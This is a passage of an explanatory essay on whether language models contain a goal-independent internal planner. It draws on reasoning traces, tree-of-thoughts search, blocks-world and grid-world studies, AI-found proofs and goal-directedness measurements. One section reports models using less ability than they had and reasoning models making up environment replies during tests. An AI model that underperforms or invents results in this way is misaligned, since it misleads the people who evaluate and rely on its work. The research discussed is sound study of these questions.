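| Try B onto C. Now the tower is A, C, B, with A at the bottom. | Proposes a move and records the result |
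| A has to end up on top, so B and C would both have to move again. That is at least four more moves. | Judges the result |
| Go back to the start and try C onto the table. | Backtracks and proposes another move |
| All three blocks are clear. Put B onto C, then A onto B. | Extends the second option |
| A is on B and B is on C, in three moves. | Tests the plan against the goal |

In its written reasoning, the model compares two first moves by how much work each would leave, and rejects one. This meets the structural definition of search, except that the candidates are in the text rather than inside the network.

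None of these lines requires much look-ahead. To write the second, the model has to identify A as the bottom block of the tower it has just described and count the blocks above it, which a learned skill could do. The rejected move stays in the text, so the model processes it again at every later token and has to treat it as abandoned.

A trace like this is an imperfect guide to the computation behind it, as Kambhampati's group has warned, and outsiders rarely see the whole trace. Anthropic's published record of one Claude agent's work on a mathematical proof includes the notes the agent kept in files, but omits its private reasoning except for the length of each silent interval.

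### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Models can pick up some of this style in pretraining, but most textbooks and papers print the finished solution without its false starts. Reinforcement learning rewards the false starts too, as long as the answer comes out right. In the simplest version, the model writes many traces for a problem and a program checks the final answers. For each trace, the learning algorithm then changes the weights in proportion to

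(R − b) × ∇ log p(trace).

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the average reward on that problem, and ∇ log p(trace) is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes the trace more likely. When the answer is right, the update therefore makes everything in the trace more likely, including any sentence that abandons a bad idea.

Suppose each idea a model tries has a 30% chance of solving a certain kind of problem. A model that always follows its first idea to the end then succeeds 30% of the time. If it can instead recognize a dead end and try up to four independent ideas, it succeeds 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, of the time. It earns the reward about two and a half times as often when it can turn back, so training makes turning back more common.

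However, the formula has no term for search, so training rewards a better first idea or a well-remembered recipe just as much as search. A developer can even turn the results of search into skill by having a model explore many lines of reasoning and then training it on the best one. Thane Ruthenis, the commenter who gave Wentworth the argument from novelty, has suggested doing this in rounds, so that each new model starts with what the last one had to search for. He wasn't sure that it would work well enough to keep costs down.

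All of this depends on having a way to check answers. Soon after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, a participant in the same forum discussion predicted that the method would work on problems with easily checked answers and plentiful training data, and fail where either was missing. The participant estimated a 50% chance that models would be superhuman on mathematics and programming benchmarks by 2028.

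### An outside program in charge

A developer can also write an ordinary program that controls the search and calls on the model only for suggestions and opinions. The best-known design is *tree of thoughts*, in which a thought is a short piece of reasoning, such as one move in the blocks problem. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes it in the vocabulary of algorithms like A*. A state is a sequence

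s = [z₀, z₁, …, z_t],

where z₀ is the user's prompt, including the goal, and each later z is one thought. The program asks the model for several possible next thoughts and adds each one to the sequence to make a new state. It then asks the model how promising each state looks and chooses one to extend. It also tests whether any state solves the problem, and it can return to a state that it passed over earlier.

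In the road-map example, a formula estimated the remaining distance. Here the estimate comes from the model's reading of the text, so the method can be used where nobody has a formula, such as in choosing between two openings for an essay. However, the guarantees of A* no longer hold. Sharon points out that the program may also fail to detect when two sequences of thoughts lead to the same place. For example, moving B onto C and back again restores the starting arrangement, but the text is longer, so the program treats it as a new state unless someone extracts the arrangement from the text.

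The model does far more of the selecting when it proposes thoughts than the program does when it chooses among them. A thought of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10⁵⁰ strings, and narrowing these to one takes about 166 halvings. Choosing the best of five proposals accounts for just over two of those halvings. Most of the strings are gibberish or say the same thing in different words, but even allowing for that, the model's share is much larger. Rohin Shah had made a similar argument about search inside a network. Sharon adds that models asked for several options in one reply tend to give a few likely ones with little variety, and that sampling each option separately often gives more variety.

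The program is the same for every problem. A new prompt changes z₀, and the proposals and ratings change with it, so the program and the model together form a planner that accepts a wide range of goals. The search loop is in ordinary, readable code. The model supplies the proposals and ratings, and each of these could be an amortized skill.

Sharon calls written reasoning linear when it runs without such a program, because steps are never revised and early errors carry through to the answer. That describes older models well, but a reasoning model can backtrack partway through its text, as in the blocks trace, so it can run some of this loop itself.

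### Clearing one tower at a time

Large blocks problems show how a model runs the loop alone. Bohnet and colleagues published a summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on their 50-block problem, in which the model had to put block b3 on block b16. The prompt listed which block was on which in scrambled order. The model found that b34 was on b3, then looked for the block on b34, and continued to the top of the tower. It did the same for b16 and found ten blocks to remove in all. It then planned to clear b3 and b16 and put b3 on b16, checked its lists against the prompt, and wrote out the steps.

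Bohnet and colleagues describe this as a depth-first traversal of each tower, with the reasoning tokens as working memory. They say the model also splits the problem into independent subproblems, one for each goal block, and solves them in turn. This greatly reduces the search. With six towers, there are up to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences of ten removals, but the model only had to follow two towers upward.

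In one series of 48 problems, Gemini had to dig a single block out of one of 12 towers, and the towers grew from about 8 blocks high to nearly 1,000 over the series. It solved only 13, but every valid plan was as short as possible, and the longest had 619 steps. In the version disguised as a graph puzzle, it solved 14, again always with the shortest possible plan, one of which had 989 steps. The planning program LAMA, limited to 60 seconds per problem, solved the two easiest.

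In another series of problems, the towers grew taller and more numerous, and goal blocks were added. Gemini solved the first 15 problems with the shortest plans, 2,252 steps in all, then failed all 16 that needed 540 steps or more. Random slips would have produced a more gradual decline. Bohnet and colleagues suspect a limit on how much reasoning the model can write, because failed attempts often used close to the maximum number of tokens. The limit can't be a fixed plan length, though, since Gemini solved disguised versions of six of those 16 problems, including one that took 1,284 steps.

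The paper's appendix lists valid plans for 14 of 43 problems and 18 of 50 in the two series where many goal blocks made up one tower. That is about a third, well below the 58% in the main text.

These results are better evidence of carefully carrying out a long procedure than of weighing alternatives. A block has at most one other block directly on top of it, so following a tower upward involves no choices. The one real decision in Gemini's summary is to treat the two towers separately, and the model seems to have made it without considering alternatives.

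The reasoning text also leaves out part of the work. At every step, the model has to find the one fact in a shuffled list that names the next block, but it doesn't write out a scan of the list. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the network might represent connected blocks close together, but they had no access to its internal activity. Whatever the method, the lookup happens within forward passes, and the written reasoning links the results in sequence.

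### Proofs that nobody had written

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a much harder test, because no known method leads to the answer. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (26 October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture. This 1991 conjecture holds that waves can focus to an extreme degree only briefly, and it implies several other famous conjectures. According to a Chinese news report by Zhang (2026), *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, the proof uses a new auxiliary differential equation. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a programming language used to check every step of a proof, was ready the next day.

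The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most specialists believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it. A model that only recombined the opinions in its training text would have supported it too.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and had run it through several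 independently written checkers.

Nobody had written these proofs down before, so no model could have recalled them. Much of each proof probably consists of known techniques, which the models may have recalled, but that isn't enough to determine which technique to use at each step. Many techniques could apply at each point in a long proof, and most of them fail, so something in the process had to try combinations and discard the failures.

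Alpöge spent months guiding Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, according to a Quanta article that Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The article contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge steered the work out of a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The single-prompt results are therefore better evidence of what models can find on their own.

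A single prompt can start a very large search. Scientific American describes an OpenAI prompt that told the model to divide its work among up to 64 parallel agents. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars into solving a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. But earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose reasoning model had settled an open question about distances between points in the plane without any scaffolding that made it search through proof strategies.

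### Work that no program can check

Models do worse on work that has no automatic test of success. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

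One reason could be that models judge their own work poorly. In a tree of thoughts, good proposals don't help if the model judges them badly. In the earlier example, trying four ideas raised the success rate from 30% to 76% because the model could recognize the idea that worked. If it had to pick one of the four at random, its success rate would still be 30%. Lean can perfectly check a finished proof, but a researcher planning a project has no similar test. The difference between the proofs and Epoch's tasks could therefore come from the judging alone, even if models can search equally well in both.

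### Whether the search is in the model

Reasoning models plainly have general-purpose search in Wentworth's input-output sense. Ruthenis and Shah discussed whether these models also support the stronger, structural claim. Others had summarized Shah's old objection as being that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, and that developers would select strongly for efficiency. Ruthenis called this ironic in hindsight, since AI companies were now eager to pay for models to generate lines of thought and discard the bad ones. He expected this process to supply a large share of AI's abilities, and he pointed out that anyone could redirect it by changing one compact element, either the prompt or the program that scores the answers. He foresaw billion-dollar runs and mentioned talk of what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be worth.

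Shah stood by his view. He had long expected the first powerful systems to be expensive to run. He saw "a world of difference" between getting better results by thinking longer and having an explicitly represented goal that a developer could reset. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would have such a goal. He agreed that a new prompt redirects a reasoning model, but the same was already true of any chatbot.

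Shah has the stronger argument about what is inside the network. Companies' spending on long reasoning shows that search can be worth its cost, but not how the network chooses each thought. Ruthenis himself distinguished the trial and error in this reasoning from the top-down planning that Wentworth had in mind. If anything, reasoning models succeed with the wasteful method that Wentworth's readers thought training would never produce.

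The search can be real even though each forward pass is simple. A computer running A* is searching, although its processor only adds two distances or compares two scores in any one cycle. But a programmer wrote the loop that determines what the processor does next. Nobody writes such a loop for a reasoning model working alone, so its weights must contain whatever determines when it continues, checks its work or backtracks.

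The planner hypothesis therefore depends on whether one mechanism makes those decisions for blocks, proofs and research plans alike. If it does, the network contains a goal-independent planner that works over many forward passes and writes its candidates as text. If the network has instead learned separate habits of turning back in mathematics, programming and puzzles, its written search is a collection of amortized skills, each for proposing or judging a step in a familiar kind of problem.

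Epoch's results fit the view that models have separate search habits for different kinds of task, since training may have taught them to keep searching only on tasks that a program could grade. Huang and colleagues' finding that written reasoning strengthened one planning ability and not the other also fits this view. But a model with one shared search mechanism would also do badly on Epoch's tasks if it judged research poorly, because it would stop at a weak draft. Researchers could test between these explanations by finding the internal activity that leads a model to abandon a line of proof, strengthening that activity, and seeing whether the model then also reconsiders its first plan for a research project.

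## Changing the goal while the environment stays the same

The clearest behavioural test for a goal-independent planner is to change only the goal. Such a planner already has a model of what each action does and a way to compare options, so it should keep most of its competence when the goal changes. A skill that training fitted to the old goal should lose most of its competence, because it contains only the responses that suited that goal.

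In the four-block deadlock, A (on C) and B (on D) have to trade places, so one of them must first go on the table. Suppose A weighs 5 kg, B weighs 1 kg, and the user asks for the plan that lifts the least total weight. Moving A to the table first means lifting 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 kg, while moving B there first means lifting 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 kg. The blocks, legal moves and final arrangement are the same as before, but the fixed rules for stacking blocks don't take weight into account, so following them gives the better plan only by luck.

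A* needs only a new cost for each move. Its estimate can then add up the weights of the unsettled blocks instead of counting them. Putting B on the table scores 1 + 6 = 7, and putting A there scores 5 + 6 = 11.

### What a chess engine would lose

Good estimates are not always this easy to replace. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* made the point with Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines a search through lines of play with heuristics for judging positions. Suppose we told Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. The search would still work, but its judgements of who is likely to win would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. (As worded, the goal is trivial, since each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. Keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40 would make the same point.)

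The commenter thought that heuristics multiply the speed of a search. Suppose a typical position has 35 legal moves and a good sense of what wins lets the program consider only five. To look six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, it then examines 15,625 sequences instead of 1.8 billion. If the new goal makes the shortlist worthless, examining 15,625 sequences isn't enough to look even three moves ahead. The commenter added that equally good heuristics for the new goal might not exist, and that finding them would probably take a separate learning process.

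Wentworth's view that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal is a partial reply. He counts subgoals that are useful for almost any goal among these heuristics. In chess, for example, protecting one's pieces helps a player keep pawns as well as win. But a heuristic that recommends giving up two pawns for an attack would be bad for a player whose goal is to keep pawns, even though it helps with winning. His reply therefore works best when the new goal needs the same resources as the old one. Stockfish's heuristics come from training for a single goal, whereas a language model has trained on text about a huge number of goals, so more of its heuristics may be reusable.

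Another participant answered that a system as specialized as Stockfish would not be generally intelligent, and that the systems that matter are those that generalize. The commenter responded that people are general too and still find some goals much harder than others. Few people, for example, would be as good at building large cubes of iron as at seeking status.

A planner should therefore lose some competence under a new objective, and it could lose a lot if its heuristics were narrow, so a large drop doesn't prove that there is no planner. The test is most informative when good heuristics for the new objective are easy to derive, as with the weighted blocks.

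### Rats, levers and stored predictions

Psychologists have long used a version of this test on animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive and then check whether the rat still presses. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of this research, moderately trained rats press less, as we would expect if they choose actions for their outcomes, but extensively trained rats keep pressing out of habit.

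Passing the test doesn't prove that an animal plans, though. It may have stored a prediction of where each action leads, which researchers call a successor representation, and multiplied it by what each outcome is worth now:

value(a) = Σ M(a, s) × R(s).

M(a, s) is the stored prediction of how much action a leads to outcome s, and R(s) is what s is currently worth. Suppose a rat in a maze finds cheese 90% of the time and water 10% when it turns left, and cheese 20% of the time and water 80% when it turns right. If cheese is worth 10 and water 4, turning left is worth 9.4 and turning right 5.2. If cheese then makes the rat ill and its worth drops to −5, turning left is worth −4.1 and turning right 2.2. The rat changes direction immediately, without looking ahead.

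The predictions stored in M fail when the maze changes. If someone moves a wall so that left now leads to water, the predictions are wrong until the rat relearns them, while an animal that plans with a map can take the new wall into account as soon as it sees it. The early lever experiments changed only the value of the outcome, so they could not distinguish between the two explanations.

A language model might likewise have learned what usually follows from each action and combine this with the preference in the prompt. To distinguish this from planning, researchers need to change the objective in one set of problems and the rules in another. A planner should do well on both sets, while a model relying on stored predictions should do well only on the first. Stored predictions describe where the usual behaviour leads, so they can also fail when a new objective requires an unusual route. The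 first set therefore needs objectives that involve outcomes the stored predictions cover.

### New targets in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids with walls. The model had to walk to a goal square one step at a time, and it could see the whole grid and reason in writing before each step. The researchers generated 300 grids, ran the model ten times on each and used A* to find the best steps.

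They then swapped the start and the goal, which reversed the task but kept the walls and the length of the best route the same. The model did about equally well, and none of their measures changed significantly. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference either. A planner would produce these results, but so would a learned skill for walking to any marked square, like the one learned by the networks of Schaul and colleagues. All the goals in this comparison are of the same kind, a marked square to reach.

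Arghal and colleagues also added a key and a locked door on the way to the goal. The model succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its steps were the best available. Then they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its mistaken steps went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

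With the door removed, the key was useless, so a planner that compared routes by length would not detour for it. The model ignored the key in most runs, but the detours it did make look more like the effect of a learned association between keys and progress.

The researchers also trained probes on the network's activity and recovered a rough map of the agent's position and goal, along with plans several steps long. The activity contained more about the layout and the longer plan before the model wrote its reasoning, and was more focused on the next step afterwards. Probes alone can't show whether the network uses this information to compare routes.

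### Playing to lose

Reversing a game's winning condition also changes only the objective. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of items from one pile, and whoever takes the last item wins. In the misère version, whoever takes the last item loses.

Suppose the piles contain one and two items. A player who wants the last item should take one from the larger pile. This leaves two piles of one, so the opponent has to take one item and leave the last. A player who wants to avoid the last item should take the whole pile of two, so the opponent has to take the only item left. The position and legal moves are the same in both cases, but the best move is different.

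*MetaNIM Arena*, a simulator described in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), poses Nim and similar games to language models under both the usual and misère rules. But misère Nim is a poor test of planning because its strategy is so close to the usual one, and a model can recall both. The usual strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. In misère Nim, the player does the same until the move would leave only piles of one, then leaves an odd number of piles instead of an even number.

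A short recipe seems to help models in ordinary Nim too. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) had models play 100 games of Nim and 100 of tic-tac-toe against each of several opponents. The models handled Nim more reliably even though it offers more moves, and the paper suggests this is likely because Nim has a short strategy. But many of the tic-tac-toe failures were invalid moves or formatting errors, which were almost absent in Nim, so the difference may not be due to strategy alone.

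A better test would use a winning condition that nobody has written a strategy for, such as being the player who empties the pile of five. The starting piles in these experiments were 1, 3, 5 and 7, so there are only 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 possible positions. A program could solve this game by working backwards through them, as it would solve ordinary Nim. A model with a general planner and enough room to write should also be able to solve it, whereas a player who knew only the binary strategy would have to guess.

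### Objectives with and without intuition

The objective can also be a score that the model has to raise by editing a text. *Searching with Intuition* (Kaashoek, 2025), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a language model on text-optimization tasks whose objectives varied in how intuitive they were. For example, making a letter friendlier is an intuitive objective, but raising a score that depends on every third letter of the text would not be. The model's success depended on its intuition for the objective and on how well the objective matched its prior expectations. It could also improve the score without being given a description of the objective.

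Kaashoek mostly used greedy search, which keeps the best text so far and looks for an edit that improves it. This method is short-sighted, which could explain poor results, so Kaashoek worked out conditions under which greedy search is the best strategy. Kaashoek concludes that the model failed because it could not propose steps in the right direction. This fits Shah's view that most of a system's competence lies in which options it generates. We would expect this failure from learned skills, but also from a planner with poor heuristics for unintuitive objectives.

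In *black-box optimization*, a model can use almost no intuition. It proposes some numbers, a program returns a score, and the model tries again. *Prior Knowledge or Search* (2026) compared three language models with CMA-ES, a standard method that samples a cloud of points and moves the cloud towards the better ones. On a set of test functions with five inputs, the models won 11, 12 and 16 of 48 comparisons. They explored less of the space, scoring between 11.8 and 29.8 on the paper's coverage measure, against 41.1 for CMA-ES. They tended to take long runs of small steps in one area, and did best on functions where heading for any plausible low point was good enough.

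Putting the same models inside a tree-search program widened coverage for all three, but the combination beat the plain model for only two. These results are evidence against the models having a strong internal search that works on any objective. The comparison is harsh, though, because CMA-ES does exact arithmetic and was designed only for this kind of task, so a person with pencil and paper would also lose to it.

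One system can handle very different objectives when an outside program controls the search. *optimize_anything* uses a language model in a search over texts such as programs, and changing the goal requires only a new way of scoring them. The system found designs that raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Flash on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, from 32.5% to 89.5%. It also found scheduling methods that cut cloud-computing costs by 40%. Searching on several related tasks together worked better than searching on each alone with the same budget per task, which supports Wentworth's idea that useful heuristics carry over between goals. The loop that compares candidates is outside the network, so these results don't show that the network could run such a loop itself.

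### Measuring how much ability a goal calls on

A low score under a new objective has two possible causes. The model may lack the ability that the objective requires, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]).

E[R] is the model's average score, E[R₀] is the score of random choices, and E[R*] is the best score possible with the abilities the model has shown elsewhere. Suppose random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average, a model's tower is 17 cm high, and the model could have reached 18 cm with its measured abilities. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A weak model can therefore have a goal-directedness of 1 if it fully uses its abilities.

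The experiments used three to five blocks with heights between 5 and 10 cm. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. In others, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones. The researchers tested each ability separately, for example by asking only for a block's height, and used 10,000 simulations to estimate what the model should have achieved on the whole task.

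If blocks of 8 and 9 cm are measured once each, they come out in the wrong order about 20% of the time. With sixteen measurements each, this happens less than once in a thousand times. When the task was only to find a block's height, the models measured repeatedly. When they needed the heights to build something, all of them measured significantly less, and most built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

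Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The length of the text did not explain the shortfall, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

Wentworth's planner calls itself on subproblems, so it should measure as carefully as the tower requires. The models seemed to measure carefully mainly when asked for a measurement, which suggests a skill tied to a type of request. They also didn't reliably look for alternatives to the first arrangement they thought of unless the researchers hinted that it might not be the best. But developers may have trained the models to keep their replies short and finish quickly, and a planner with that additional aim would also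 take fewer measurements. All eight models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) had proposed a simpler measure, based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few states. They tested it in small artificial environments. Neither measure takes into account how a system chooses its actions, so a driver who follows the surveyor's signposts would get the same score as one who runs A*.

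### A task as a pattern of activity

To find out what a prompted goal does inside a network, researchers can look at how the network represents the task. A prompt can set a task by example. Given "tall : short, early : late, hot :", a language model will continue with "cold", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a *function vector*. To build one, researchers average the output of each of these heads over prompts that demonstrate the task and add the averages together:

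v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ.

They then add v to the network's activity on a new prompt. If that prompt contains only "fast :", the model tends to give the opposite, as if it had seen the examples. The effect is strong in the middle layers and also occurs in ordinary text that looks nothing like the examples.

Hendel and colleagues described similar *task vectors* in the same year. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the two as one idea and examines whether a vector for understanding negated sentences also works on negated sentences it was not built from. Persona vectors use the same technique of averaging and adding, but for a character trait instead of a task.

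A function vector could be the input to a planner, like the goal coordinates given to A*, or it could equally be a switch that selects one of many skills. Moving the vector would change the task in either case, so the experiments don't favour either explanation.

Todd and colleagues also found that they could add some function vectors together to get a new, more complex task. For example, one might add a vector for picking the last item in a list to one for naming a country's capital. This is evidence only against a simple switch between unrelated skills, because an amortized skill can take parameters that add up in a meaningful way. Moreover, tasks like finding opposites require no plan, so a planner would have little to do even if the network had one.

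### Swapping the goal inside the network

To separate a planner from a switch, researchers would have to look at what happens after the network has represented the goal. The running example suits this because the full tower calls for moving C to the table first, while the smaller goal of B on C calls for putting B there immediately. An experiment could have four steps:

1. Record the network's activity while the model solves each problem.
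2. Copy the representation of the second goal into the run with the first goal, and check that the model now puts B on C.
3. Disable later components one at a time under each goal to find the ones that turn the goal into a move.
4. Compare the two sets of components, and repeat with very different objectives, such as lifting the least weight or building the tallest tower.

If the network switches between skills, it should use different components for the new goal, whereas a goal-independent planner should compute the new plan with the same components. Suppose the network has 1,000 attention heads and 20 of them matter for each goal. Two randomly chosen sets of 20 would share 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 heads on average, so an overlap of 15 would be strong evidence that the two goals rely on shared components.

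Some of that sharing would not be evidence of search, because every mechanism has to read how the blocks are stacked. A single fixed rule that accepts any goal would also use the same components for every goal, without comparing plans. To show internal search, the researchers would have to find the network's predictions for moves it didn't choose, alter one, and see whether the choice changes as it should under each goal.

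No published experiment on a language model has yet included all of these steps with unrelated goals. Maar and colleagues' comparison of rhymes with questions covers only some of them.

The table lists each mechanism's predictions for this test and the others. Few predictions follow from persona simulation alone, because another mechanism has to produce the plans. The row for written search covers only separate habits, because a shared search mechanism would have the same predictions as a goal-independent planner.

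| Mechanism | New objective | Interacting subgoals | Plan length | Effort as difficulty grows | Damage to shared components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized skills | Large loss, unless the objective resembles trained ones | Succeeds where training taught the right order | Near the shortest on familiar problems, unreliable on others | Stays about the same per step, while errors increase | Harms related tasks only |
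| Recalled procedure | Follows the old procedure, unless it recalls one for the new objective | Succeeds if the procedure fixes the order | Valid, but often longer than necessary | Grows with the length of the plan | Harms tasks that use the same procedure |
| Persona simulation | Also varies with the character's skill and motives | Depends on the underlying mechanism | Depends on the underlying mechanism | Depends on the underlying mechanism | Damage to the character's representation changes aims more than abilities |
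| Separate habits of written search | Small loss in areas where training rewarded search, large loss elsewhere | Finds conflicts by trying different orders, in those areas | Near the shortest if the model can judge its drafts | Grows with the number of options it tries | Harms search in one area and leaves the others intact |
| Goal-independent planner | Small loss, or a larger one if its heuristics suited only the old objective | Finds conflicts by predicting the results of each order | Near the shortest until the search budget runs out | Grows with the number of options, less so with good heuristics | Harms planning for every kind of goal, but leaves facts and rules intact |
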